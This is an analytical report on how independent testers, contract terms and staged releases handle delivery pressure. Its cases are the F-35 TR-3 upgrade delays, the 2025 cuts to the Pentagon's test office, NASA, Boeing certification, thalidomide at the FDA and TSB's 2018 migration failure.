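Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, who ran the programme, ended the pause by approving a cut-down version of the software on 3 July 2024. He first consulted the armed services, the programme's steering board, pilots, maintenance crews and industry. Developers had made this version more stable by disabling some combat functions that already worked on TR-2 jets. It was good enough for training, and a later release was supposed to add full combat capability.

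Deliveries resumed that month, but General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, said, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

### How many jets were waiting?

Published counts of the parked aircraft range from 72 to 120. The Pentagon declined to give a number until the last jet had left, on 1 May 2025. The programme office then said 72 jets had been in long-term parking, according to Defense One's *Lockheed has cleared backlog of stored F-35s*. That count of 72 is the best figure for aircraft stored because of TR-3.

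The higher figures for parked jets came from outside the programme. TWZ estimated more than 90 and perhaps 120, while The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) gives a reported maximum of 110. These estimates may include jets that were waiting for other reasons. In February 2025, Lockheed had to store 52 aircraft because parts were missing. GAO also mentions "potentially over 100" parked jets, but this was what officials feared, not a count.

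As more jets wait in storage, each month of delay costs their owners more flying time than the month before. If six jets a month go into storage, 72 are waiting after a year. Their owners lose 108 aircraft-months of use in the first six months and 324 in the next six, because 36 jets are already waiting when the second period begins. A contract that charges the same sum for every day of delay puts steady pressure on testers, but here the pressure increased every month because the production line was still running.

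### What remained untested in 2025

Lockheed had delivered 158 jets with TR-3 by the end of September 2025, according to DOT&E, equal to about a fifth of the American fleet. None of the jets that went to the US services was combat-capable on delivery. GAO reported a higher number, 174, for that May, most likely because it included other buyers' aircraft while DOT&E counted only American ones.

Testers had not completed any dedicated operational testing of TR-3 in the form customers were receiving. Such testing covers complete missions against realistic threats, normally with the software version squadrons will use. The programme office had judged two successive TR-3 versions unsuitable for it, and testers were waiting for a third.

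Testers were also short of aircraft. They need eight fully equipped jets for most missions, and because some are always under repair, the programme has to plan and pay for 12. Delays in funding and contracts made that difficult. The many new jets on training airfields did not solve the shortage, because a test aircraft needs special instruments and modifications.

The upgrade also affected testing of the older TR-2 jets, because the programme had converted most of its developmental test aircraft to TR-3. Operational testers therefore spent much of the year helping developers by flying unfinished TR-2 software. Developers had planned three iterations of the latest TR-2 version and a release in March 2023. By September 2025 they had made at least 13 iterations, and squadrons still did not have that version.

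A joint team from the United States, Britain and Australia carries out the operational tests. In February 2024 it stopped operational testing of this software because of critical faults and poor stability, and allowed only a limited restart that October. In fiscal 2025 the team reported 17 deficiencies, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the deficiencies affected functions that had worked in earlier versions, so developers had evidently not retested enough of the old software after changing it.

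The team also carried out only three of nine planned cyber security tests, mainly because it had lost staff. The only aircraft it had for these tests were permanently grounded, and developers also needed them for software work, so the team had to avoid anything too disruptive.

The programme's published reliability figures leave out some of the instability that delayed TR-3. When the sensors or displays malfunction, a pilot may have to reset the mission systems in flight, which could be very dangerous in combat. The maintenance system cannot record these resets automatically, and pilots have often failed to report them after landing.

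DOT&E attributes these gaps to unstable software and to shortages of money, staff and suitable aircraft, most of which would have delayed the tests even if no deliveries had been promised. The promised deliveries mattered because the programme kept producing aircraft, and later delivering them, before the tests were done.

### A temporary restriction

The jets were already about a year late when Schmidt approved the cut-down software. The table shows how the expected date for full capability kept changing. The milestones differ slightly because some officials spoke of finishing TR-3 and others of combat capability. The last row comes from Airforce Technology's *Snapshot*, which reports what observers believe the Pentagon expects.

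| When the expectation applied | Expected date |
| --- | --- |
| Original plan | 2023 |
| December 2023 | April to June 2024 |
| January 2025 | During 2025 |
| September 2025 | 2026 |
| June 2026 | 2027, for full combat certification |

Lockheed and the Pentagon disagreed on whether TR-3 was finished. In January 2026 the company announced that it had achieved the "completion of TR-3" in 2025. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which checks contractors' work for the Pentagon, found that TR-3 had not met all its system-level requirements as of 8 January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in UNN's *Lockheed Martin reports record F-35 deliveries with two-year delay*. Both statements could be true if Lockheed meant that it had delivered the last planned software and the agency meant that the system as a whole did not yet meet its requirements.

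The restriction may have eased for some jets, because DOT&E's statement described their condition on delivery, and the programme had planned to start adding limited combat software in July 2025 to aircraft already delivered. In June 2026 Schmidt's successor, Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, told senators that squadrons had 22 of 55 planned Block 4 capabilities and would get six more that summer, as reported in Military Times' *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system* (2026). Those figures cover the wider upgrade and do not show how many TR-3 jets can fight.

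GAO's annual review of F-35 production and modernisation might have helped to answer this question, but the Pentagon blocked its public release for the first time since the reviews began in 2005. Officials said the report contained restricted but unclassified information, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). Congress's defence committees received the report, while the public got only the title and the date, 25 June.

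Owners have started upgrading their older jets. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) reports that an American naval depot finished its first conversions from TR-2 to TR-3 that June. If a jet is converted before the full software is ready, it could temporarily be less capable in combat than it was before.

### How the partners responded

Denmark needed F-35s at home to train crews and replace its F-16s, some of which it had promised to Ukraine. In June 2024, when new jets were not arriving, it announced that it would bring home the six F-35s it used for training in Arizona. The late computer that was holding up new jets in Texas had also put pressure on Denmark's commitment to deliver F-16s to Ukraine.

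Denmark added 16 aircraft to its planned fleet in 2025 despite the delay. Belgium received its first jet on home soil that year, and Norway received its last. These facts come from Lockheed Martin, which did not say how many of the jets were restricted to training. Repeat orders do not prove that a customer was content with the delays, because a country that has trained its pilots and built its bases for one aircraft would find it expensive to switch.

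Britain had more to lose from the restriction because it already relied on the F-35 in combat. On 9 June 2026 the government disclosed that 13 of its 47 jets had TR-3. Airforce Technology thought these were probably suitable only for training, which would leave 34 that could fight, including four based in the United States. Three months later a minister told Parliament that his department had not seen GAO's withheld report (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*). Britain may know a good deal from its people on the joint test team, but it lacked an audit that American legislators could read.

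A restricted jet would be less of a problem for Germany at first, because a new owner has to spend years training crews anyway. Germany planned to send its first eight aircraft to Arkansas for pilot training from autumn 2026, bring the first jets to Germany in late 2027 and reach full operational capability by 2029. By contrast, an air force that is about to retire its old fighters needs the new ones to be able to fight.

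Partners will bear more of the consequences of such decisions in future. In *Pentagon aims for 80% F-35 readiness by 2030, program chief says*, Aydogan (2026) reports that Masiello expects almost 800 F-35s in Europe within a few years, fewer than a tenth of them American.

### Was it a reasonable compromise?

The pause is good evidence that testing can hold up a delivery. The Pentagon refused jets from its most important fighter programme for a year, although squadrons were waiting and the factory was still running. Lockheed delivered 98 aircraft in 2023, below its earlier record of 142.

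The programme office ended the pause when it did for two main reasons. It thought leaving perhaps a hundred or more aircraft parked at the contractor's plants was too risky, because an event such as a storm could have damaged many at once. It also wanted the services to use the jets for training while Lockheed finished the software, so that crews could get used to the new equipment and air forces could set up new squadrons.

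These reasons were sensible in July 2024. If the Pentagon had waited for combat-capable software, Lockheed would have had at least 174 jets in storage by the following May. Schmidt had evidence that the cut-down version was stable enough for safe flight, and because the jets were limited to training, no pilot would have to rely on the missing functions in battle. Ukrainian crews, by contrast, took the glide bomb into combat after testers had checked little more than its safety. The Pentagon also gave the F-35's buyers some protection by withholding part of the price of each jet.

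The earlier decision to keep building at full speed is harder to defend. GAO found that planning for high production before TR-3 was ready contributed to the services having to accept jets that could not fight. It acknowledged that changing agreed quantities can affect costs, but thought a smaller order might free money for more urgent needs.

Slowing production might have done less harm than it seemed, because suppliers could not keep up anyway. In February 2025 the last stage of production was short of more than 4,000 parts, twice the historical average. Some of the same suppliers also make spares for jets in service, which badly needed them. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that American F-35s could perform all their missions 38 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 but only 25 percent in fiscal 2025. According to Military Times, Masiello named software problems and short-lived canopies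 as the main reasons jets could not perform all their missions. Incomplete jets also lowered the figure. Masiello blamed the fleet's wider readiness problems on years of buying too few spares.

Accepting the restricted jets also made the delay less visible. Lockheed delivered a record 191 in 2025, but 93 of them had been due in earlier years, and the total counts combat aircraft and trainers together. The software slipped again after customers stopped refusing the jets, but the evidence cannot establish that their acceptance caused this, since an important TR-3 sensor was also late and would not have been ready before 2026 in any case.

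The programme soon faced a similar choice over a radar, and by June 2026 the US Marine Corps had accepted six F-35s without one. The new model was late, and the old one did not fit because it needs a different bulkhead (the internal wall that holds the radar), so the jets carry ballast in the nose. Sözcü's *Sipariş ettikleri F-35'lerin parçası eksik geldi*, a Turkish newspaper report, says Masiello's reason was to avoid blocking the production line, and that the jets can be used only for basic pilot training until they get their radars. It also reports that the Pentagon defends concurrency as a deliberate risk to get new technology into service sooner.

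In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed announced a plan to build 850 more jets for the United States over ten years, along with foreign orders, at a rate of 156 aircraft a year. Lockheed Martin's *New Framework Agreement for Multiyear F-35 Production and Sustainment* (2026) promises lower prices and a more stable supply of parts. Congress still has to authorise and fund the plan. In 2025 officials said 156 a year was the most the factory could build. If the contract fixes that rate until the late 2030s, the Pentagon will find it even harder to slow production the next time an upgrade fails its tests.

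## Who can stop a release when a customer is waiting?

When a customer is waiting, most people involved in a release have a reason to want it to go ahead. An independent test authority is a testing body that does not answer to the people responsible for the delivery date. Its power depends on who appoints and pays the testers, whether they can block a release or only report on it, and who can overrule them. The table compares the Pentagon's operational test office with three other arrangements: the technical authorities who check NASA's projects, the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator, and the FDA reviewer who handled thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

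| | Who appoints them | Who pays them | What they can do | Who can overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon test office | The president appoints the director, with the Senate's consent | The Defense Department | Hold back full-rate production until they have reported | The Pentagon can proceed after a bad report |
| NASA's technical authorities | NASA's engineering, safety and medical chiefs | NASA, from outside the project's budget | Refuse to agree that a risk is acceptable | Senior managers, up to NASA's administrator |
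| Boeing's certifying staff | Boeing, with the regulator's approval | Boeing | Refuse to sign for the regulator | The regulator |
| FDA reviewer in 1960 | The FDA | The FDA | Return an application as incomplete | Her superiors |

### A report that has to come first

Congress created the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, in 1983. The law makes it independent of every official responsible for buying weapons and lets its director take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The president can dismiss the director but has to tell Congress why.

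The office gets its main power from the testing chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Operational testing must be complete before a major weapon can go beyond low-rate initial production, the early lots built before the Pentagon commits to full output. Computer simulation alone does not count as a test. The director approves the test plan and its funding in writing before testing begins, and decides how many weapons the testers need. The contractor's employees may help run the tests only in jobs they would also do in combat.

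The director then reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot make its final decision on full-rate production until the Secretary and the defence committees of Congress have the report. Congress must get the same text as the Secretary, who may add comments but cannot edit it.

The Pentagon can order full production of a weapon even if the report finds it unsuitable, but it would have to defend that decision to legislators who had read the same report.

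The law also sets no firm limit on the early lots produced before the final decision. Another part of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to give Congress the reasons if those lots exceed 10 percent of planned production. If the Pentagon sends a weapon into operational use early, the director only has to report as soon as practicable. GAO was already complaining about the early lots in its report *Low-Rate Initial Production Used to Buy Weapon Systems Prematurely* (1994).

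The F-35 programme followed the rule, and DOT&E submitted its report the month before the Pentagon approved full-rate production. But by then buyers already had about 990 aircraft and the factory had come within a tenth of its maximum yearly output, so there was little production left to hold back.

Congress tried a more specific rule for the F-22. Before production began, the Secretary had to certify that pilots had flown 433 hours of tests or justify going ahead without them. Production still began after only the 200 hours GAO reported, so in practice the rule required an explanation but did not stop production.

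Funding is another weakness, because the programme being tested pays for its own operational tests. If it is late and over budget, it has to fund the tests and its repairs from the same budget. DOT&E reports that funding constraints in the F-35 programme will make it difficult to adequately test weapons with the first TR-3 software ready for operational testing.

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also put its senior civilian leaders on leave and ended all contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the deployment of weapons. He expected to save more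 than $300 million a year.

Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) listed 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". Unnamed sources cited in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) said the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield, finally provoked the order. Officials had worried that test oversight would make the project slower and more expensive. One source said the office had heard that Golden Dome "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump".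 The sources also described long-standing friction between the office and the armed services, so Golden Dome was probably not the only reason. But Hegseth's own memorandum includes the complaint about speed.

The order did not change the law, so the office must still report before full-rate production. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO examined what the smaller office could do. The table gives GAO's figures for authorised civilian posts in five areas.

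| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |

By January 2026 the whole office was back up to 45 civilian posts. Its oversight list had also shrunk, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, there were almost four programmes per civilian post, up from about two before the order. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

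The shorter oversight list is weaker evidence of harm than the workload is. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, says the main reduction came on the day of director nominee Amy Henninger's confirmation hearing. In *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, it names two new infantry weapons, one of them the XM7 rifle, among the programmes dropped.

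Another route around the office, the middle tier of acquisition, was already growing. It is a fast procedure for prototypes and early fielding, and it lies outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such projects, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational tests.

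GAO found an increased risk of undetected faults but did not identify any case in which the cuts had let a faulty weapon reach troops. A year is too short to expect many such cases. The F-35 missed cyber security tests mainly because the joint test team lost staff. DOT&E does not link that loss to its own reorganisation, so the missed tests are not evidence of the order's effects.

Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth had put in charge of DOT&E, wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had kept its objectivity and independence. The report was still detailed and critical about the F-35. But by August 2026 the office had restricted its annual reports, including old ones, to people with a Defense Department access card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing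 reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish them online, and quotes a letter of objection from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross.

An office that cannot block a release can influence it only through the people who read its findings. Some secrecy about weapons is reasonable, but here it means that the public, and probably many people in the countries that buy the weapons, can no longer read those findings.

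### NASA's second chain of command

After the Columbia shuttle accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA put an authority in charge of technical requirements and all waivers of them. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

NASA now has two chains of command. In one, project managers handle budgets and schedules. In the other, engineers, safety specialists and doctors have separate funding and must agree that a serious risk is acceptable before a manager can accept it. When people might get hurt, those taking the risk must also consent.

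Anyone on a project can also register a formal dissent, which goes up through both chains, to NASA's administrator if necessary. A manager may continue the work while others consider the dissent, but must tell the next level up.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the second shuttle flight after Columbia, because foam might still break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that waiting would leave fewer years to fly the remaining missions before the shuttle's retirement and create worse schedule pressure later. The two men did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right.

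The procedure at least brought the objection to the person making the decision, whereas the objections engineers raised the night before Challenger's launch never reached the launch director.

The second chain offers less protection when the whole agency wants the same outcome. Separate funding keeps a project manager from cutting an engineer's budget, but engineers who work for NASA may still share the agency's wish for a second company to carry astronauts. The second chain was in place when NASA put astronauts on Starliner without resolving the thruster problem.

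### Company employees who sign for the regulator

The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work. These employees are in a difficult position because their employer loses money if they refuse to sign off. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress tried to protect them with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020.

The act makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with an employee's work for the FAA. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning the employee other duties that conflict with certification. The FAA can fine those responsible. It must also approve the people the company selects for this work and provide advisers they can contact directly.

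The act also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its certifying staff, which left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first. It also found a gap between what senior managers believed about Boeing's safety culture and what other employees experienced.

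In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the certifying staff to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although that person had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. If the allegation is right, the ban on such pressure did not prevent it. The ban did give the FAA grounds to punish the company, but the proposed fine also covered hundreds of other violations and was small for a manufacturer of Boeing's size.

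The FAA can also take back certification work it has delegated to a manufacturer. From 2019 its own inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and the agency began to return part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025. This protects the decision better than a fine does because the person signing the certificate no longer depends on Boeing for a salary, but the FAA needs enough inspectors to do the work.

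### The thalidomide application

In September 1960, when Frances Kelsey had been at the FDA for about a month, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug was already popular in West Germany. Merrell hoped to launch it early the next year.

The law at the time favoured release, because a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing within 60 days. The FDA could block a drug if the evidence of safety was inadequate, but the law did not require proof that the drug worked. For Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, the most useful power was to rule an application incomplete. The 60 days then started again only when the company submitted more data.

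She used this power repeatedly. She and her colleagues thought Merrell had too little evidence on how the body absorbed the drug and the effects of long-term use. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken it, and asked Merrell to investigate. That May she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

Merrell's representatives contacted Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer handling the company's thalidomide application, about 50 times by phone, letter and visit. They also complained to her superiors, who could have overruled her but supported her. In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Merrell gave up its application in March 1962. The drug had harmed about 10,000 children around the world.

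Kelsey did not predict the birth defects when she first returned the application. The delay helped because patients elsewhere were already taking the drug, so evidence kept arriving while she waited. The delay also did little harm to American patients, since other sedatives were available.

Her authority also didn't cover research use. Merrell could legally distribute the drug for research while the application was pending, and it gave more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors. The FDA later confirmed 17 American children with birth defects caused by thalidomide. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on research with new drugs and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. It also ended automatic approval, so a company now needs the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, even if the reviewer runs out of time.

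### Do independent testers just cause delay?

Independent testers may get the blame if they pass a bad weapon, but they don't bear the cost of delivering a good one late. In the worked example with a delivery penalty, each extra week cost the developer 100. A tester who bore none of that could keep testing as long as there was any chance of finding another fault.

This is a good reason to have testers report what they find and leave the release decision to someone accountable for both delays and failures. The case for this arrangement is weaker when that person has promised the delivery date.

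Hegseth made a related argument in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." As with the glide bomb sent to Ukraine, someone has to test the weapon to learn whether it works well enough to justify that trade.

GAO's 2000 study of testing provides some evidence that more early testing need not lengthen projects. Boeing had delivered its 747-400 airliner late and had to assign 300 engineers to problems it had not found in development. It did much more early testing on the later 777, and the FAA certified that aircraft for overseas flights based on test results instead of the two years of service it normally required. Intel spent about $500 million replacing flawed Pentium processors, then moved much of its checking to the design stage. Its later processors were many times more complex but took no longer to develop.

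Weapons programmes that put off tests did not save time. DarkStar, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, was supposed to take two years and cost $106 million. It crashed on its second test flight. The Pentagon cancelled it after four years and nine months, having spent $212 million without finding out whether it was useful to the military. Managers had overruled testers because of funding and schedule pressure. Managers also overruled testers for these reasons on a Navy missile, which later failed in realistic conditions.

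GAO compared well-regarded companies with troubled weapons programmes, so the contrast probably exaggerates the average benefit. The study is also stronger evidence for early testing than for independent testing. DOT&E's operational tests come near the end, when a fault is expensive to fix, and they can delay the project they examine. In the companies GAO visited, testers had influence more because they helped products succeed than because they could withhold approval. Pentagon managers, whose funding may depend on a test, have more reason to fear testers.

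GAO first recommended that the Pentagon stop scheduling major tests in the same budget year as major funding decisions. The Pentagon refused because it thought this would delay weapons and raise costs, and GAO dropped the idea.

The 2025 cuts are expected to save $300 million a year, but discovering problems late is also expensive. The first version of the THAAD missile cost $1.7 billion more than planned. Ignoring inflation, the office would save as much as the cuts if it prevented one such overrun every five or six years. There is no good evidence that it does, and THAAD's problems occurred while the office existed. It might do better if its staff saw designs sooner.

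Quade also proposed, in the DOT&E annual report, that operational testers work with programme managers from early in development, when faults are cheaper to fix. GAO's evidence supports the idea, but DOT&E would need staff to follow many projects long before their final tests, and in January 2026 it had five civilian posts for land weapons.

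## Which contract terms and staged releases protect testing?

Testers who cannot block a release have more influence if the supplier's payment depends on their test results. The contract that sets the delivery date can include this condition. It can also reward the supplier for delivering on time whether or not the system works, and the F-35 contracts have done both.

### Paying for a result

Acceptance criteria protect testing only if they require a result, such as hitting the target in 18 of 20 flights. A supplier could meet a requirement to "complete 20 test flights" with a missile that missed on half of them. The criteria should also specify who judges the result, because a supplier that gets paid for passing has reason to prefer an easy test.

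A buyer can still waive its own criteria. GAO found that the F-35 office closes some variance requests by permanently accepting the fault in exchange for something else, such as a lower price. Much like the warranty on the Army trailer's brake, a discount compensates the buyer without protecting the pilot.

Withholding part of the price gives the supplier a reason to finish the work. While the Pentagon was refusing F-35s with the unfinished TR-3 computer upgrade, it held back $7 million per jet, according to Defense One (2024). Once it began accepting them with cut-down software, it held back about $5 million each. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief, said, "We will not pay for that which we have not received." The $5 million was about 6 percent of the average price of the F-35A, the Air Force's version, which Reuters put at $82.5 million.

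The programme office told FlightGlobal in August 2024 that it would release the money "as combat capability is delivered". According to GAO, Lockheed gets a portion when it meets certain criteria, such as validating that weapons work or completing the new processor. In January 2025, FlightGlobal reported, the office said that Lockheed had met criteria worth $1.2 million per jet, reducing the sum withheld to about $3.8 million. GAO still gave a figure of about $5 million in September 2025. On these figures, the total withheld for the 174 jets delivered under these terms by May 2025 was between about $660 million and $870 million.

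Lockheed therefore earned back about a quarter of the money before American squadrons had received any combat-capable TR-3 jets. This was reasonable if the company had finished a difficult part of the work. But a finished processor is not evidence that the aircraft can fight, so the last and largest instalment should depend on operational tests.

A withheld payment also costs the supplier less than the amount withheld, because the supplier eventually gets it back. At 6 percent interest, waiting a year for $5 million costs about $300,000. Nobody can say how much later TR-3 would have been without the withholding, since there is no similar programme to compare it with.

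### Paying for punctuality

The F-35 contracts also included fees for on-time delivery. Under the contract for Lots 12 to 14, Lockheed could earn part of the fee on a jet that was up to 60 days late, but the amount fell each day. GAO found that Lockheed earned a large share of the available fee for Lots 13 and 14 despite late deliveries. Aircraft were an average of 61 days late in 2023 and 238 days late in 2024, when all 110 were late.

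A punctuality fee can encourage a supplier to deliver early when a withheld payment encourages it to finish testing first. Suppose a supplier can deliver a restricted jet today or a fully tested one in 50 days. It would earn a $600,000 punctuality fee by delivering today, and the fee falls by $10,000 for each day it waits. If it delivers the restricted jet, the buyer will withhold $5 million until the jet passes its tests.

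- If the supplier delivers today, it keeps the whole fee and loses about $41,000 in interest on the withheld money.
- If it waits, it loses $500,000 of the fee, and the rest of its payment also arrives later.

The buyer would have to withhold about $61 million, nearly three quarters of the price of an F-35A, for the interest on that sum to match the daily loss of the fee. A much easier option would be to pay the fee only for a jet that has passed its tests by the promised date. The supplier then couldn't collect the fee by handing over an unfinished jet.

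Pratt & Whitney's engine contract shows how one clause can cancel out another. In 2024 the company delivered all 123 engines late, by an average of 155 days, up from 68 the year before. It lost more than $10 million in fees for lateness across three production lots. But it still earned tens of millions for doing well on quality tests and keeping assembly time down, and the fees for quick assembly alone outweighed the penalties. Before signing, a buyer should add up what the supplier would earn in each likely outcome, including late delivery and delivery with tests missing.

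GAO also objected that the programme gave Lockheed a second chance to earn fees it had lost on Lots 15 to 17. When it became clear that Lockheed would miss most of the on-time fee, the programme redirected more than $100 million of it to software laboratories. It used over $100 million more for repairs, TR-3 hardware and test stands. For testing, extra laboratory capacity was a better use of the money than a reward for punctuality, but it would have helped more if the programme had bought it before the software was late.

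### Stopping the clock

A charge for late delivery gives a supplier a reason to play down a defect found shortly before the deadline. Suppose engineers find a dangerous fault two weeks before delivery, and fixing it and retesting the system will take six weeks. At $125,000 a day, roughly the rate in the contract for the missile defence site in Poland, the four-week delay would cost the supplier $3.5 million. In the release-time model, a charge like this can make the best release date months earlier.

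The contract can suspend the charge for late delivery while a safety defect is open. The supplier might then blame the defect for unrelated delays, so someone outside both delivery teams should decide how many days the repair and retest need. The contract can still require the supplier to pay for the repair. The suspension covers only defects that somebody has found, and a supplier could avoid finding any by dropping tests, so the contract should also list the tests that the supplier must complete before acceptance.

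Reserving time in the schedule for retesting reduces the need to pause the delivery deadline. Suppose each full round of tests takes three weeks and has a 40 percent chance of finding a fault that prevents release, and each repair takes another three weeks. A schedule with time for only one round has a 60 percent chance of being met. Adding six weeks for a repair and a second round raises this to 84 percent, and another six weeks raises it to 94 percent. Designers who run late must not be able to use these weeks, or the extra time will be gone before testing starts.

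### How a British bank chose its date

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had many procedures for deciding whether its new computer system was ready. The system still locked many customers out of their accounts when it went live in April 2018. The fullest description is in the *Final Notice* (2022), in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the bank's two regulators, explained why it was fining TSB.

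When Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015, TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group but was still using Lloyds' computers. Sabadell expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB to a version of Sabadell's system, and announced that the move would be complete by the end of 2017. TSB's planners worked backwards from that date and told the board that the plan was "aspirational". The contract with Lloyds would have let TSB stay on Lloyds' system until July 2024.

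TSB's board maintained that it would not move until the bank was ready. In September 2017 the board accepted that a November move was impossible and asked for a new plan. Executives promised to set the new date "once and with confidence". Nine days later, before the plan was finished, TSB announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018.

An outside consultancy had just estimated that, at the recent pace, passing all the remaining user tests would take 33 weeks and passing a reduced set of 38,848 would take 23. The new plan allowed about 15 weeks for nearly all of a slightly larger set. The tests finished in April, after 28 to 30 weeks, and only because TSB postponed some functions.

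| Tests | First plan | Second plan | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User tests | March 2017 | December 2017 | Ended in April 2018, with some functions postponed |
| Performance, security and recovery | July 2017 | November 2017, with extra tests until March | Ended in mid-April 2018 |
| Repeat of earlier tests after code changes | None | January 2018 | No separate phase, but some repeats during other tests |
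| Trial transfers of data | August 2017 | January 2018 | No clean trial after the user tests were complete and stable |

The second plan included principles meant to limit risk, such as running fewer kinds of test at the same time. TSB broke that principle to meet the April date. Running tests in parallel can save time, but a change made after one test may invalidate another. Testers also had to rerun some performance tests, which had failed because the functions they needed were not finished.

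By then the pressure to keep to the schedule had grown. In January 2018 TSB learned that it had to move by June to keep its method of calculating how much capital it must hold. In February Sabadell told investors that the move would take place on 21 April.

### The test in one data centre

TSB's new system had two data centres that were supposed to share customers. TSB had no separate copy of the system for performance tests, so it ran most of them on equipment that was already serving customers. A full test of online banking across both centres would have put cash machines out of service for three or four hours. At the end of February a testing committee decided to run the test anyway.

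SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary building the system, then proposed using only one centre, and TSB agreed outside the committee without recording the decision. TSB assumed that the two centres were identical, and that if one could handle the load, two could handle it easily. The final test report, circulated the afternoon before the board met, said live performance should be better than in the tests.

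But the fault was in how the centres worked together. A customer could log in at one centre and have the next request sent to the other, which had no record of the session. The FCA thought a test across both centres would probably have found the fault. On the first Monday, only about 10 percent of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded.

### What the supplier confirmed

On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent TSB a letter that TSB took as confirming that the system was ready. The letter mentioned confirmations from three of SABIS's four critical suppliers, which SABIS had requested only the day before. The fourth arrived on 10 April, the day the board decided to give Lloyds formal notice.

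The companies' confirmations were partly predictions. All but one listed unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS wrote of its own remaining tests that "we will not find any cause for concern". TSB did not ask for an updated letter when the tests were due to finish.

The board's papers did not include the letter. The board relied on a paragraph from TSB's IT department stating that SABIS "will have performed" its obligations by the time of the move. Executives had asked the bank's risk team to end its oversight on 8 April to avoid distracting staff. On 18 April the board approved the move subject to outstanding issues, although eight essential functions had still not passed their tests or been given a workaround.

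The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for TSB, concluded that SABIS "was not ready to operate" the system. According to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*, the firm found that TSB had not assessed SABIS as it would an outside company, because both belonged to Sabadell. The firm also called the IT chief's view that TSB was ready "ill-judged" (Williams, 2019).

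TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the review. It said the board had relied on extensive testing, nine successful rehearsals and early launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. The data transfer, which TSB had rehearsed, worked. But a pilot of that size could not show how the system would cope with millions of users, and the services launched early were simpler than those still to come.

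IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, had seen no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria". TSB replied that IBM had been there only three days (Finextra, *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*). TSB did have criteria, and the main memo to its board ran to 972 pages, but many of the answers were assurances from people who were relying on someone else's.

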